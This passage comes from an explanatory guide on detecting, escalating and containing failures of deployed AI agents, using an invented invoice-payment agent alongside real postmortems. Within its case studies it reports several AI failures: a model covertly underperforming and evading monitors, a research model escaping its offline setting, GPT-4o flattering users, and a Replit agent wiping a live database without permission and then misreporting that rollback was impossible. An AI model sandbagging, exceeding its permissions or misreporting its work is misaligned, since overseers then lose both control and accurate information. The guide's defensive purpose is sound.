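The harm doesn't always grow steadily. A bank may be able to return a wrong payment in full until the recipient withdraws the money, after which the whole sum is lost. In that case, acting an hour sooner makes little difference unless it lets the company act before the withdrawal.

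Srivastava also asks for limits on how large, fast and widespread a failure can become before anyone contains it. For example, the payment system could stop the agent after 20 payments in an hour to accounts that the company has never paid before. If the faulty update sends money to such accounts, this limit keeps the average loss to about $10,000, even if nobody is watching. The limit would not help if the update sent money to the wrong existing suppliers.

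### What recorded incidents show about severity

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* is the main public attempt to rate the severity of AI incidents. It uses a language model to read reports from the AI Incident Database and rate each incident from negligible to catastrophic on 13 types of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed a June 2026 version with 1,498 incidents. The tracker rated direct financial harm as negligible in 1,166 of them and catastrophic in ten.

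So most recorded incidents did little direct financial harm and a few did a great deal. But the company can't use these proportions as the probabilities of small and large losses. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported financial harm, such as an offensive image. People report incidents voluntarily, so the database probably includes few minor payment errors. The tracker rates each incident separately, so it misses harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses.

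Statistical summaries of the ratings also need careful interpretation. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value on their concentration measures does not mean greater severity. Environmental harm ranks highest on their two main measures, mostly because so many incidents have the same low rating. In an older version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage.

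The ratings are uncertain. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers separately rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They then settled their differences, and the researchers compared eight language models with the agreed ratings. Several models matched those ratings at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other, but the reviewers' agreement was low, and ten incidents are too few to show how well the models rate rare catastrophes.

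Language models' ratings can also cluster in a narrow band of a scale, which would blur the difference between serious and extreme harm. Their ratings can change between runs, too. Across all the tracker's classifications, not only severity, the most consistent model repeated its answer 94% of the time and the least consistent 69%.

An increase in severe incidents is also hard to interpret. According to an older page from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the number of incidents with moderate or severe harm of several types almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, but nobody knows how much the use of AI grew. The invoice company can still use a report of a large payment fraud as a stress scenario and calculate the loss from its own invoices and payment limits.

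## Measuring whether and how fast failures are detected

When a failure does more harm the longer it continues, its cost depends on how soon someone notices it. The faulty update that misdirects every payment costs the invoice company $125,000 an hour until someone notices and stops it. The company therefore needs to estimate what share of failures its checks detect and how long detection takes. The figures for the invoice agent are again invented.

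Four quantities describe a check. The table gives them for a clerk who audits a random sample of payments and for a program that monitors every payment.

| Quantity | Meaning | Clerk's audit | Automated monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of payments that the check examines | 5% | 100% |
| Sensitivity | The share of wrong payments it recognises, among those it examines | 80% | 90% |
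| False-alarm rate | The share of correct payments it flags as wrong | Close to 0% | 1% |
| Delay | The time from the payment to the result of the check | Same day | Seconds |

Detectability, the probability that a check detects a given failure, is coverage multiplied by sensitivity. The audit catches 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% of wrong payments, and the monitor catches 90%. This formula holds for the audit only if the clerk picks payments at random. If the clerk audits only the largest payments and a fault affects only small ones, the audit will never find it.

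Monitoring all activity can take a lot of computing power. OpenAI monitors all training and evaluation runs in which its most capable models use tools, and estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity.

### Why most alarms can be false

At the usual error rate of 0.1%, the agent makes two wrong payments and 1,998 correct ones a day. On average, the monitor flags 1.8 of the wrong payments and about 20 (1%) of the correct ones. So 92% of its alarms are false, even though it classifies 99% of payments correctly. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time.

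With p for the error rate, S for sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

share of alarms that are real = p × S ÷ (p × S + (1 − p) × f).

If the error rate rises to 1%, nearly half of the alarms from the same monitor are real. For half of the alarms to be real at the usual error rate, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09%. To estimate what share of alarms will be real, a buyer therefore needs its own system's error rate as well as the vendor's figures for sensitivity and false alarms.

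A monitor whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful. A clerk who reads the 22 payments it flags each day sees, on average, 1.8 of the day's two wrong ones, whereas reading 100 random payments a day would turn up a wrong one only about once every ten days. But with eleven false alarms for every real one, the clerk may stop reading carefully. If the clerk recognises only half of the wrong payments that the monitor flags, the monitor and clerk together catch 45% of all wrong payments, even though the monitor flags 90%.

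The company should also keep a small random audit. The monitor may be unable to detect some kinds of error, such as a payment that matches a false entry in the supplier file, and a random sample gives the clerk some chance of finding them.

### How long random checks take

Suppose the company has only the 5% audit, and a fault raises the error rate to 1%. The agent then makes 20 wrong payments a day, and the audit catches 4% of them, or 0.8 a day. The average wait for the first catch is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 days. In general,

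average detection time = 1 ÷ (payments per day × error rate × coverage × sensitivity).

The audit often takes longer than the average time to catch its first wrong payment. If it catches d wrong payments a day on average, the chance that it has caught none after t days is about e^(−d × t). That chance falls to about 5% when d × t is 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05, which is also why the rule of three works.

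| Error rate | Wrong payments a day | Caught a day | Average wait for the first catch | Wait in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 0.8 | 1.25 days | Up to 3.7 days |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.08 | 12.5 days | Up to 37 days |

A rarer error takes longer to find, but the average number of wrong payments made by then is the same. The audit has a 4% chance of catching each wrong payment, so the agent makes 25 on average, up to and including the first one caught. If each loses $500, the average total loss is $12,500. Doubling the audit to 10% of payments would halve both the number of wrong payments and the loss.

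These formulas assume that wrong payments arrive steadily and independently. If a fault produces 20 wrong payments in one afternoon and then disappears, the audit has a 56% chance of catching at least one. If it misses all 20, it never finds the fault.

Periodic checks need a different calculation. Suppose the accounts team reconciles the books every 30 days and has an 80% chance each time of noticing a fault that is still going on. The fault starts halfway through a period on average, so the next check is 15 days away. Missed checks add another 7.5 days on average, for a total of 22.5:

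average detection time = interval × (1 ÷ chance of noticing − ½).

Weekly reconciliation would reduce this to just over five days, provided that the team is as thorough each week as it was each month.

Automated monitoring can be much faster. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes. The run stopped about two and a half hours later, which shows why a company should record detection time and response time separately.

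### Detecting a rise in the failure rate

Even at the usual error rate, the audit catches an error every 12.5 days, so a single catch does not show that anything has changed. To detect a rise, the company must judge whether catches are coming closer together than usual. The standard method is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which keeps a running total of the evidence. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) traces the first major field use of the pass-or-fail version to hospitals, where statisticians tracked whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had risen above an acceptable level.

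After each audited payment, the company updates the total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score).

The score for each audit result is the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at the feared error rate of 1% than at the usual 0.1%. A caught error is ten times as likely, so it adds 2.3 to the total. A payment that passes the audit is slightly less likely, so it subtracts 0.0072, or about 0.72 over a day in which all 100 audits pass. The company does not let the total fall below zero, so that a long run of passed audits cannot hide a new fault. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

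| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 1% | Wrong payments by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (any caught error) | 12.5 days | 1.25 days | 25 |
| 3 | 88 days | 2.7 days | 55 |
| 4 | 172 days | 3.3 days | 67 |
| 4.5 | About a year | 4.0 days | 80 |

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. Moving from the first row to the last means 55 more wrong payments each time there is a real fault, but one fewer unnecessary investigation about every two weeks. If faults are rare and investigations are expensive, that is probably worth it. Auditing 20% of payments instead of 5% would divide all the times in the table by four, including the time between false alarms.

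Hospitals sometimes set the threshold by the chance of a false alarm they will accept over a fixed period. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) gives the example of a hospital that performs one operation a day and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year.

CUSUM also works for measurements, such as the minutes the agent takes per invoice. The company takes the amount by which each measurement is above normal, subtracts an allowance of half the shift it wants to detect, and adds the result to a running total. SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, calculates that this allowance and a threshold of five standard deviations give one false alarm every 465 observations and detect a shift of one standard deviation after about ten observations.

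A CUSUM chart's advantage over judging each observation separately is greatest when the change is small but lasting. In *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025), which uses records of escalator faults and repairs, the evidence from the CUSUM chart was strong enough for an alarm by the 16th observation. A chart that checked only for single extreme values never raised an alarm, even at a much more lenient setting.

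Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that companies should monitor deployed language models in this way. The simplest version assumes that observations are independent and that only the failure rate changes. In practice, users adapt to earlier answers, and the change may come from the inputs, the tools or the documents the model retrieves. At the invoice company, confusing invoices from a new supplier might set off an alarm even though the agent hasn't changed. Xie adds that an alarm may invalidate earlier guarantees, in which case the company could no longer rely on the upper bound from its 3,000 tests.

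### Measuring a detector

So far the 80% sensitivity has been an assumption. The company can measure it by planting wrong payments among the real ones, without telling the clerks which are planted, and blocking the planted payments before any money leaves the bank. If the clerks catch 40 out of 50, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 90%. The company can learn very little from a small trial. A clerk who catches all three planted errors could still have a sensitivity as low as 37%, by the same calculation as for a clean test record.

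Planted errors should resemble natural ones in type and difficulty. If most of them are wrong payment amounts, the trial won't show whether clerks notice duplicate payments. The trial also has to cover every step until someone who can act learns of the error. A monitor may flag an error correctly but send the alert to a mailbox that nobody reads.

Another approach compares two independent checks. Ecologists use it to count animals, by marking those they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose the audit department and an outside accountant separately examine the same month's payments. One finds 40 wrong payments, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The accountant found 24 of the department's 40, or 60%, so the accountant's 30 are probably about 60% of the total:

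estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50.

Between them they found 46 different wrong payments, so they probably both missed about four.

The estimate is too low if both checks tend to miss the same errors. Suppose there were really 100 wrong payments, of which 50 were easy to spot and 50 were invisible to both checks. If the department caught 80% of the easy ones and the accountant 60%, the expected counts would be the same as above, and the estimate would still be 50. Two language models are a poor choice for this method because they often make the same mistakes. An audit and a supplier's complaint are more independent, although suppliers rarely report overpayments.

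A company may also want to know how often new kinds of failure will occur, since it probably has no check for them. The usual estimate, called the Good-Turing estimate, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. The reasoning is that a kind seen only once could easily not have appeared at all. If 3,000 carefully checked payments include six kinds of failure that appeared only once, then about 0.2% of future payments, or four a day, will fail in a new way.

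*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper bound that stays valid however often a developer looks at the results. A team can stop testing as soon as the bound is low enough, whereas stopping this way would invalidate the ordinary calculation. On records of real coding sessions, the bound was tighter than a standard one that allows only a single look. The paper also shows how to use a cheap, imperfect grader for part of the work. But the method needs a reliable way to recognise failures, so it cannot account for failures that no check would recognise.

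### Failures that nobody finds

Companies often report the average time to detect a failure. They can calculate it only from the failures they detected, so it leaves out the worst cases.

Suppose a full review of the year's payments turns up 100 wrong ones. The ordinary checks had found 60 of them after two days on average and another ten after 40 days. They had missed the other 30, each of which had gone unnoticed for at least 90 days. The average time to detection is 7.4 days for the 70 failures the checks found, but at least 32 days when the 30 they missed are included.

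The bias can also make an improvement look like a setback. If a new check starts to find errors that used to stay hidden for months, the average detection time goes up.

Statisticians call the missed cases censored, meaning that the company knows only that detection took longer than a certain time. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier method. For each day, it calculates what share of the failures still undetected and under observation were found that day, then combines those shares into a curve showing the total share found over time. From the curve, the company can read results such as "60% found within a week and 70% within two months". These are more useful than an average or the single detection score that failure mode and effects analysis assigns to each failure.

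Published tests of AI monitors report missed failures in different ways. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) tested monitors that look for faults while a small language model trains. A conventional monitor completely missed the effect of duplicated training data, which the paper reports as no alarm in 600 steps. The paper is just as careful about false alarms, claiming only that they took at least 140 steps to appear, because it had just three training runs.

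*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models could warn that a training run was about to fail. The researchers counted each missed failure as zero warning time, so misses lowered the average warning time. The language models given the most information caught only 22% to 36% of failures, with false alarms on about one in five healthy runs.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) reports the detection delay only for the cases its detector caught. The detector flagged hallucinations 11 to 13 tokens after they began, compared with 31 for a simpler method. These figures are hard to interpret without the share of cases each method caught, because a detector that catches only the obvious ones can look very fast.

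### Six faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

Two postmortems from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show how these problems arise in practice. They are the company's own accounts, but unusually detailed about dates and causes.

| Fault | Started | Fixed or reversed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
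| A wrong setting corrupted the output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most likely token | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Worse answers, with no consistent pattern |
| Claude Code did less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Users found it less intelligent |
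| Claude Code kept deleting its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Forgetful and repetitive behaviour in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| A new instruction limited the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The first three faults appear in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer inputs. Users began to complain early that month, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers made the fault much worse, and for an hour on 31 August the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. By then the other two faults had also started.

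The average rates don't show how unevenly the harm fell. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform.

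Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. It deployed a routing fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on 18 September. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic told users on 9 September that it had found and resolved two faults. On 12 September it added that the second had also affected Opus 3.

The company's tests missed the faults for several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass. The evaluations were also noisy. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests would lower an average score by less than one percentage point, even if every misrouted request failed. Bjarnason and colleagues saw coding scores change by more than that when they repeated an evaluation. Privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which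 made the bugs harder to reproduce. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's change to the servers.

A workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a related problem had also hidden the compiler bug. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause of that problem, and this exposed the compiler bug. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and settings, and the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

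Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the other three faults. In the first, the company deliberately lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning, and told users about it, because the tool had sometimes reasoned for so long that it seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users disagreed, and the company reversed the change after 34 days.

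The second was a bug. To save money when someone returned to an idle session, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, but it kept deleting it at every turn. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

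The third change was an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer. It passed several weeks of testing. The investigators saw the 3% drop only when they ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the instructions at a time.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but did not resolve all three problems until 20 April.

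Both times, users noticed the decline before Anthropic's evaluations did. Their complaints prompted the 2025 investigation and led engineers to the fault in Opus 3. In 2026, Anthropic credited people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. User reports have very wide coverage, but they are noisy and mostly lack the detail needed to find a cause. Users also report only what they can see, so the invoice company may never hear from a supplier it has paid twice, although an unpaid supplier will complain quickly.

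After the first incident, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. After the second, it promised to test every change to Claude Code's instructions more broadly, make releases more gradual, and have more staff use the same version as the public. Limited internal use of an OpenAI model built for long tasks similarly revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations.

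### Gaps in current monitoring

NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) collects the difficulties that organisations report, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers. It records what practitioners and researchers said, but does not measure how many failures their monitors miss.

Some of the difficulties limit coverage. Logs are scattered across companies' systems, staff use AI tools on personal accounts, and privacy law can prevent companies from sharing records. Other difficulties limit sensitivity, and the biggest of these is the lack of reliable answers to compare outputs with, because labels for live data often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist. Participants also found it hard to establish a normal level of performance, and without one they could not say how large a change should trigger a review.

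Participants did not agree on how often to monitor, and one asked whether "continuous really mean[s] continuous". Some were also unsure what to do once a monitor finds something unusual. Participants wanted more feedback from users but expected only unhappy users to answer pop-up surveys. They also described a lack of trusted standards, too few qualified staff and weak incentives to report incidents.

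A system may also hide its failures. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed covert underperformance by one of its models, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

Some of these problems have partial solutions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with many labels from another model. In a test where questions became too hard for the monitored model, the combined labels raised an alarm sooner than human labels alone. The gain was larger when the labelling model was more accurate.

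Customers of a hosted model can also check whether the provider has changed it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the model a single letter and records the probabilities it gives to the most likely next tokens. These vary slightly from one request to the next, so the test compares averages over several requests. It could detect a single step of extra training. The researchers monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 36 likely changes at six of the ten providers.

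At the prices used in the paper, hourly monitoring costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking the model 100 algebra questions. The method only works with services that return token probabilities, and only 23% of those on one large marketplace did. It also doesn't show whether a change made the model better or worse. An alarm would give the invoice company a reason to repeat its tests.

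### Whether a detected failure reaches the right people

Detecting a failure helps only if someone able to act learns of it, and organisations usually have rules about which incidents to pass on. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined how well such rules work for incidents that may need an international response. They wrote eight criteria based on existing AI laws and on practice in health, finance and other fields, then applied them to ten cases.

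Under their criteria, five cases qualified for escalation and two for a lower-level alert, while three were discarded. The five included a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude, and the mass production of sexualised images of real people with the chatbot Grok. One of the alerts concerned an exposed database that had caused little known harm but could have caused much more. The discarded cases were an alleged poison plot with no confirmed use of AI, a military system outside the scope of the rules, and an alleged failure by OpenAI to warn the authorities about a dangerous user. The last did not count as an AI incident because AI had not caused the danger, though it might have helped to detect it.

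Gomez and colleagues identify four features of current rules that cause incidents to go unnoticed:

- Some rules require confirmed harm. If someone steals a model, its developer may see the theft but not what the thief does with it. Health authorities avoid this problem by requiring countries to report any case of smallpox immediately.
- Most rules assess each incident separately. Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour at its peak, and each one alone might rate as only moderately severe. EU financial rules require firms to add together incidents with the same cause.
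- Some thresholds are too vague to test, such as the EU AI Act's "serious harm to a person's health". Others are too high. California's law sets one at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which leaves out many serious incidents.
- The rules expect an event with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Harm of that kind has no single moment that would trigger a report.

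For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues recommend setting a tolerance in advance and escalating when the rate, severity or spread of harm departs from its normal level, as banks do with fraud losses. This requires agreed categories of harm and enough data to know what is normal. Few organisations outside the large AI developers have such data.

The study is small, and other assessors might have classified some of the cases differently. It also had no independent list of correct decisions, so five escalations out of ten is not a measure of sensitivity. A company can still easily check its own rules for the weaknesses the study describes. If the invoice company escalates only single errors above $10,000, it will not escalate a fault that underpays 200 suppliers by $100 each. A second rule, based on the weekly total of errors with the same cause, would catch it.

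## Measuring how fast and how well the organisation responds

A failure can continue after an organisation detects it. When an OpenAI research model reached a public chatbot, the training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. An organisation should time each stage of its response separately so that it can find where such delays occur and shorten them.

Suppose a faulty update causes the invoice agent to get every payment wrong, and the monitor has just raised an alert. The table shows how the response might go. All figures for the invoice agent are again invented.

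| Stage | Complete when | Who needs what authority | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging | A named person has accepted the alert | The clerk on duty may open any payment record | 20 minutes |
| Finding the cause | Someone knows enough to choose a way to stop the harm | An engineer may read the agent's logs and the list of recent changes | 90 minutes |
| Deciding | Someone orders the stop | The duty manager may suspend the agent without asking the finance director | 60 minutes |
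| Containing | The agent can send no more payments, and the bank has a list of those to recall | The clerk may cut the agent's access to the bank and request recalls | 10 minutes |
| Repairing | The engineers have removed the cause | An engineer may change the prompt, tools or settings | 2 days |
| Verifying | Tests show that the fault has gone and the repair has broken nothing else | Someone who did not make the repair may refuse a restart | 1 day |

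The response time, from detection to containment, is three hours, during which the agent makes another 750 wrong payments. Repair and verification take far longer, but the agent is switched off during both, so the main drawback is that suppliers wait for payment or clerks pay them by hand.

The company doesn't have to find the cause before it contains the failure. If the clerk may suspend the agent on suspicion alone, containment takes 30 minutes and the agent makes 125 more wrong payments instead of 750. Halving the time engineers need to find the cause would save only 45 minutes. The company still needs to find the cause afterwards, because stopping the agent may not be enough. If the supplier file contains a false account number, a clerk who makes the payments by hand will send money to the same wrong account.

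Some organisations don't acknowledge the problem. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, analysed 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and found an explicit remedial action in 6,893 of them. They sorted the actions using an existing list of safeguards drawn from published frameworks, but had to add four categories, including one for restricting or correcting the system and one for avoidance and denial. Organisations may still have acted in the incidents covered by the other 29% of articles, since several articles may cover one incident and a journalist may leave out the response.

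### The authority and the means to stop

The person who sees the alert is often junior and may be alone. If only the finance director can suspend the agent, it keeps running until someone reaches the director, who may be on a flight. Wrongly letting the agent continue can cost far more than wrongly stopping it, which delays some payments by a few hours. It therefore makes sense to let one clerk stop the agent but require two people to restart it.

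AI developers' published policies are often vague about when they would halt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to develop or deploy a model, but none scored above 50% for committing to halt when safeguards prove insufficient, and most scored 25% or less. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which leaves xAI to decide both whether the risks meet that description and whether to act.

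Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Final authority typically rests with senior executives, and nine of the twelve policies scored zero on whether the company has an executive dedicated to risk. OpenAI's policy is unusual in letting the board reverse a decision by management. While the review was under way, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, though it published its reasons at length. The scores cover only what companies have published, and some companies may have clearer internal rules. But when a policy uses the word "may", outsiders cannot tell whether anyone would stop a system.

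Authority is of little use without a technical way to stop the agent, and the company has to build that before it needs it.

| Means | What must exist beforehand | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | A stored copy of the earlier prompt, tools and settings, and a provider that still offers the earlier model | Payments already sent, and any fault in the supplier file |
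| Rate limit | A cap on payments per hour, enforced by the payment system | Wrong payments below the cap |
| Revoked permissions | Bank credentials that only the agent uses, so that staff can cancel them without locking themselves out | Payments already waiting at the bank |
| Shutdown | A switch that works even if the agent does not respond, and clerks who can pay urgent invoices by hand | Everything the agent was supposed to do |

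All four should work from outside the agent, because an instruction to stop is just another prompt, which the agent may misread or ignore.

### The time budget

How fast a response must be depends on how soon the fault becomes dangerous. Engineers in functional safety, the discipline that deals with failures in control systems, turn this into a budget. In ISO 26262, the international standard for road vehicles, the fault-tolerant time interval is the time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The design must satisfy

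detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval.

Suppose a fault in a car's power steering would pull the car out of its lane after 200 milliseconds. A monitor that takes 50 milliseconds to detect the fault and 100 to cut the motor is fast enough, with 50 to spare. But if it checks only every 150 milliseconds, it is too slow, because the fault may start just after a check.

The invoice agent has a much longer interval. Suppose the bank always recovers a payment if the company requests a recall within 24 hours of the payment leaving. The company then loses the money from a wrong payment only if it takes longer than that to detect the error and request the recall.

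| Check | Longest time from payment to detection | Time from detection to recall | Total | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, with a clerk watching for alerts | Seconds | 3 hours | About 3 hours | Yes |
| Daily audit that reports at 5 pm, with staff on call | 8 hours | 3 hours | 11 hours | Yes |
| Daily audit that reports at 5 pm, with nobody working until 9 am | 8 hours | 19 hours | 27 hours | Not for the earliest payments |
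| Monthly reconciliation | 30 days | 3 hours | Over 30 days | Almost never |

In the third row, the faulty update takes effect at 9 am and the audit finds it at 5 pm, but the staff go home and don't finish their three hours of work until noon the next day. By then the bank can no longer recall payments sent before noon on the first day. The company loses three hours of payments, which at 250 an hour and $500 each come to $375,000. Paying someone to stay until 8 pm would prevent the whole loss, while a better audit would make no difference.

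The company has to use the longest plausible times, not the averages. If detection and response together take ten hours on average, some cases may still take 30, and the bank's deadline applies to each payment separately. For example, if the agent pays invoices every day but the staff don't work weekends, a fault that starts on Saturday morning can continue for 48 hours before anyone looks at it.

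The company has no time to react to some harms, such as the disclosure of a supplier's bank details. It can only prevent them, for example with a filter that blocks account numbers in outgoing email.

### When the stop has to be automatic

Suppose the company switches to instant payments, which the bank cannot recall. Every wrong payment is now an immediate loss, and the budget depends on how much the company is willing to lose to a single fault:

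longest acceptable time = acceptable loss ÷ loss per hour.

If the finance director accepts a loss of up to $50,000, and the faulty update costs $125,000 an hour, the company has 24 minutes from the start of the fault to stop the agent. Even the clerk who can suspend the agent on suspicion takes 30 minutes, so the stop must be automatic.

The monitor raises about 22 alerts on a normal day, nearly all of them false, so automatically stopping the agent at every alert would make it useless. Suppose instead that the payment system suspends the agent after ten alerts in one hour. Normal traffic produces fewer than three an hour, and if the alerts are independent, chance alone would trigger a stop about three times in two years. When the faulty update makes every payment wrong, the monitor flags 90% of them and reaches ten alerts in under three minutes, and the company loses about $5,500.

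The same trigger is poor at catching smaller faults. If the error rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the monitor raises fewer than five alerts an hour, so it would take more than five working days on average to reach ten in one hour. But at that error rate the agent makes only 20 wrong payments a day, so people have more time to find the problem. The company can therefore leave slow faults to its staff and use the automatic stop for fast ones.

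Stopping must also leave the system in a condition that does no harm, which engineers call a safe state. An invoice agent can safely switch off, since most suppliers can wait a day to be paid. Switching off a system that adjusts a patient's medication may be unsafe, so it would need to hand control to a person or a simpler device.

### The GPT-4o case and two faster incidents

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the response:

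- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the rollout, which it completed the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of watching early use and feedback, staff concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to reduce the harm.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI started a full rollback to the previous version. It took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

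OpenAI took about three days to detect the problem and roughly two more to contain it fully. The prompt change was quick because it did not require a new model, and it reduced the harm during the slower rollback. OpenAI also acted before it fully understood the cause. It initially believed that several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together caused the problem by weakening the main signal that limited sycophancy.

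Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although none of them specifically named sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, as did the results of an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the new version. It later called this the wrong decision.

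The decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. OpenAI does not say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. But the possible harm was large, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a few more days of testing would have done little harm by comparison. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over behaviour problems even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to the release process.

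Agents can cause harm much faster. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists the accidental deletion of a company's code among recent harms. In a widely reported case from July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and it restored the data.

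| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Replit agent, July 2025 | OpenAI research run, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the failure began | A two-day rollout to ChatGPT users | One command that the user had not approved | A model that should have been offline reached a public chatbot |
| Detection | About three days, from feedback and internal signals | After the deletion, when the user checked | 15 minutes, from an automated monitor |
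| Containment | A prompt change the same night, then a rollback lasting about a day | Too late, because the deletion was complete | About two and a half hours after the alert |
| What could have reduced the harm most | Acting on the testers' warning, or a test for sycophancy | Denying the agent permission to delete live data | A faster or automatic stop after the alert |

Faster detection would have helped most with GPT-4o, once the update was released, but it would not have saved Lemkin's database. Only restricting the agent's permissions could have prevented that deletion, and only a working backup could reverse it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones, so that an agent working on an application could not reach the application's live data.

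### Measuring the response before an incident

The invoice company can use timed drills to measure how long its response takes before a real failure happens. In each drill, someone triggers a realistic alert without warning the staff and records when each stage ends. The payments are fake, and the bank knows about the exercise. Some drills should take place at night, at weekends and while the usual manager is away, because the response is likely to be slowest then. Stelling and colleagues gave NVIDIA the highest score for emergency procedures because it commits to regular safety drills.

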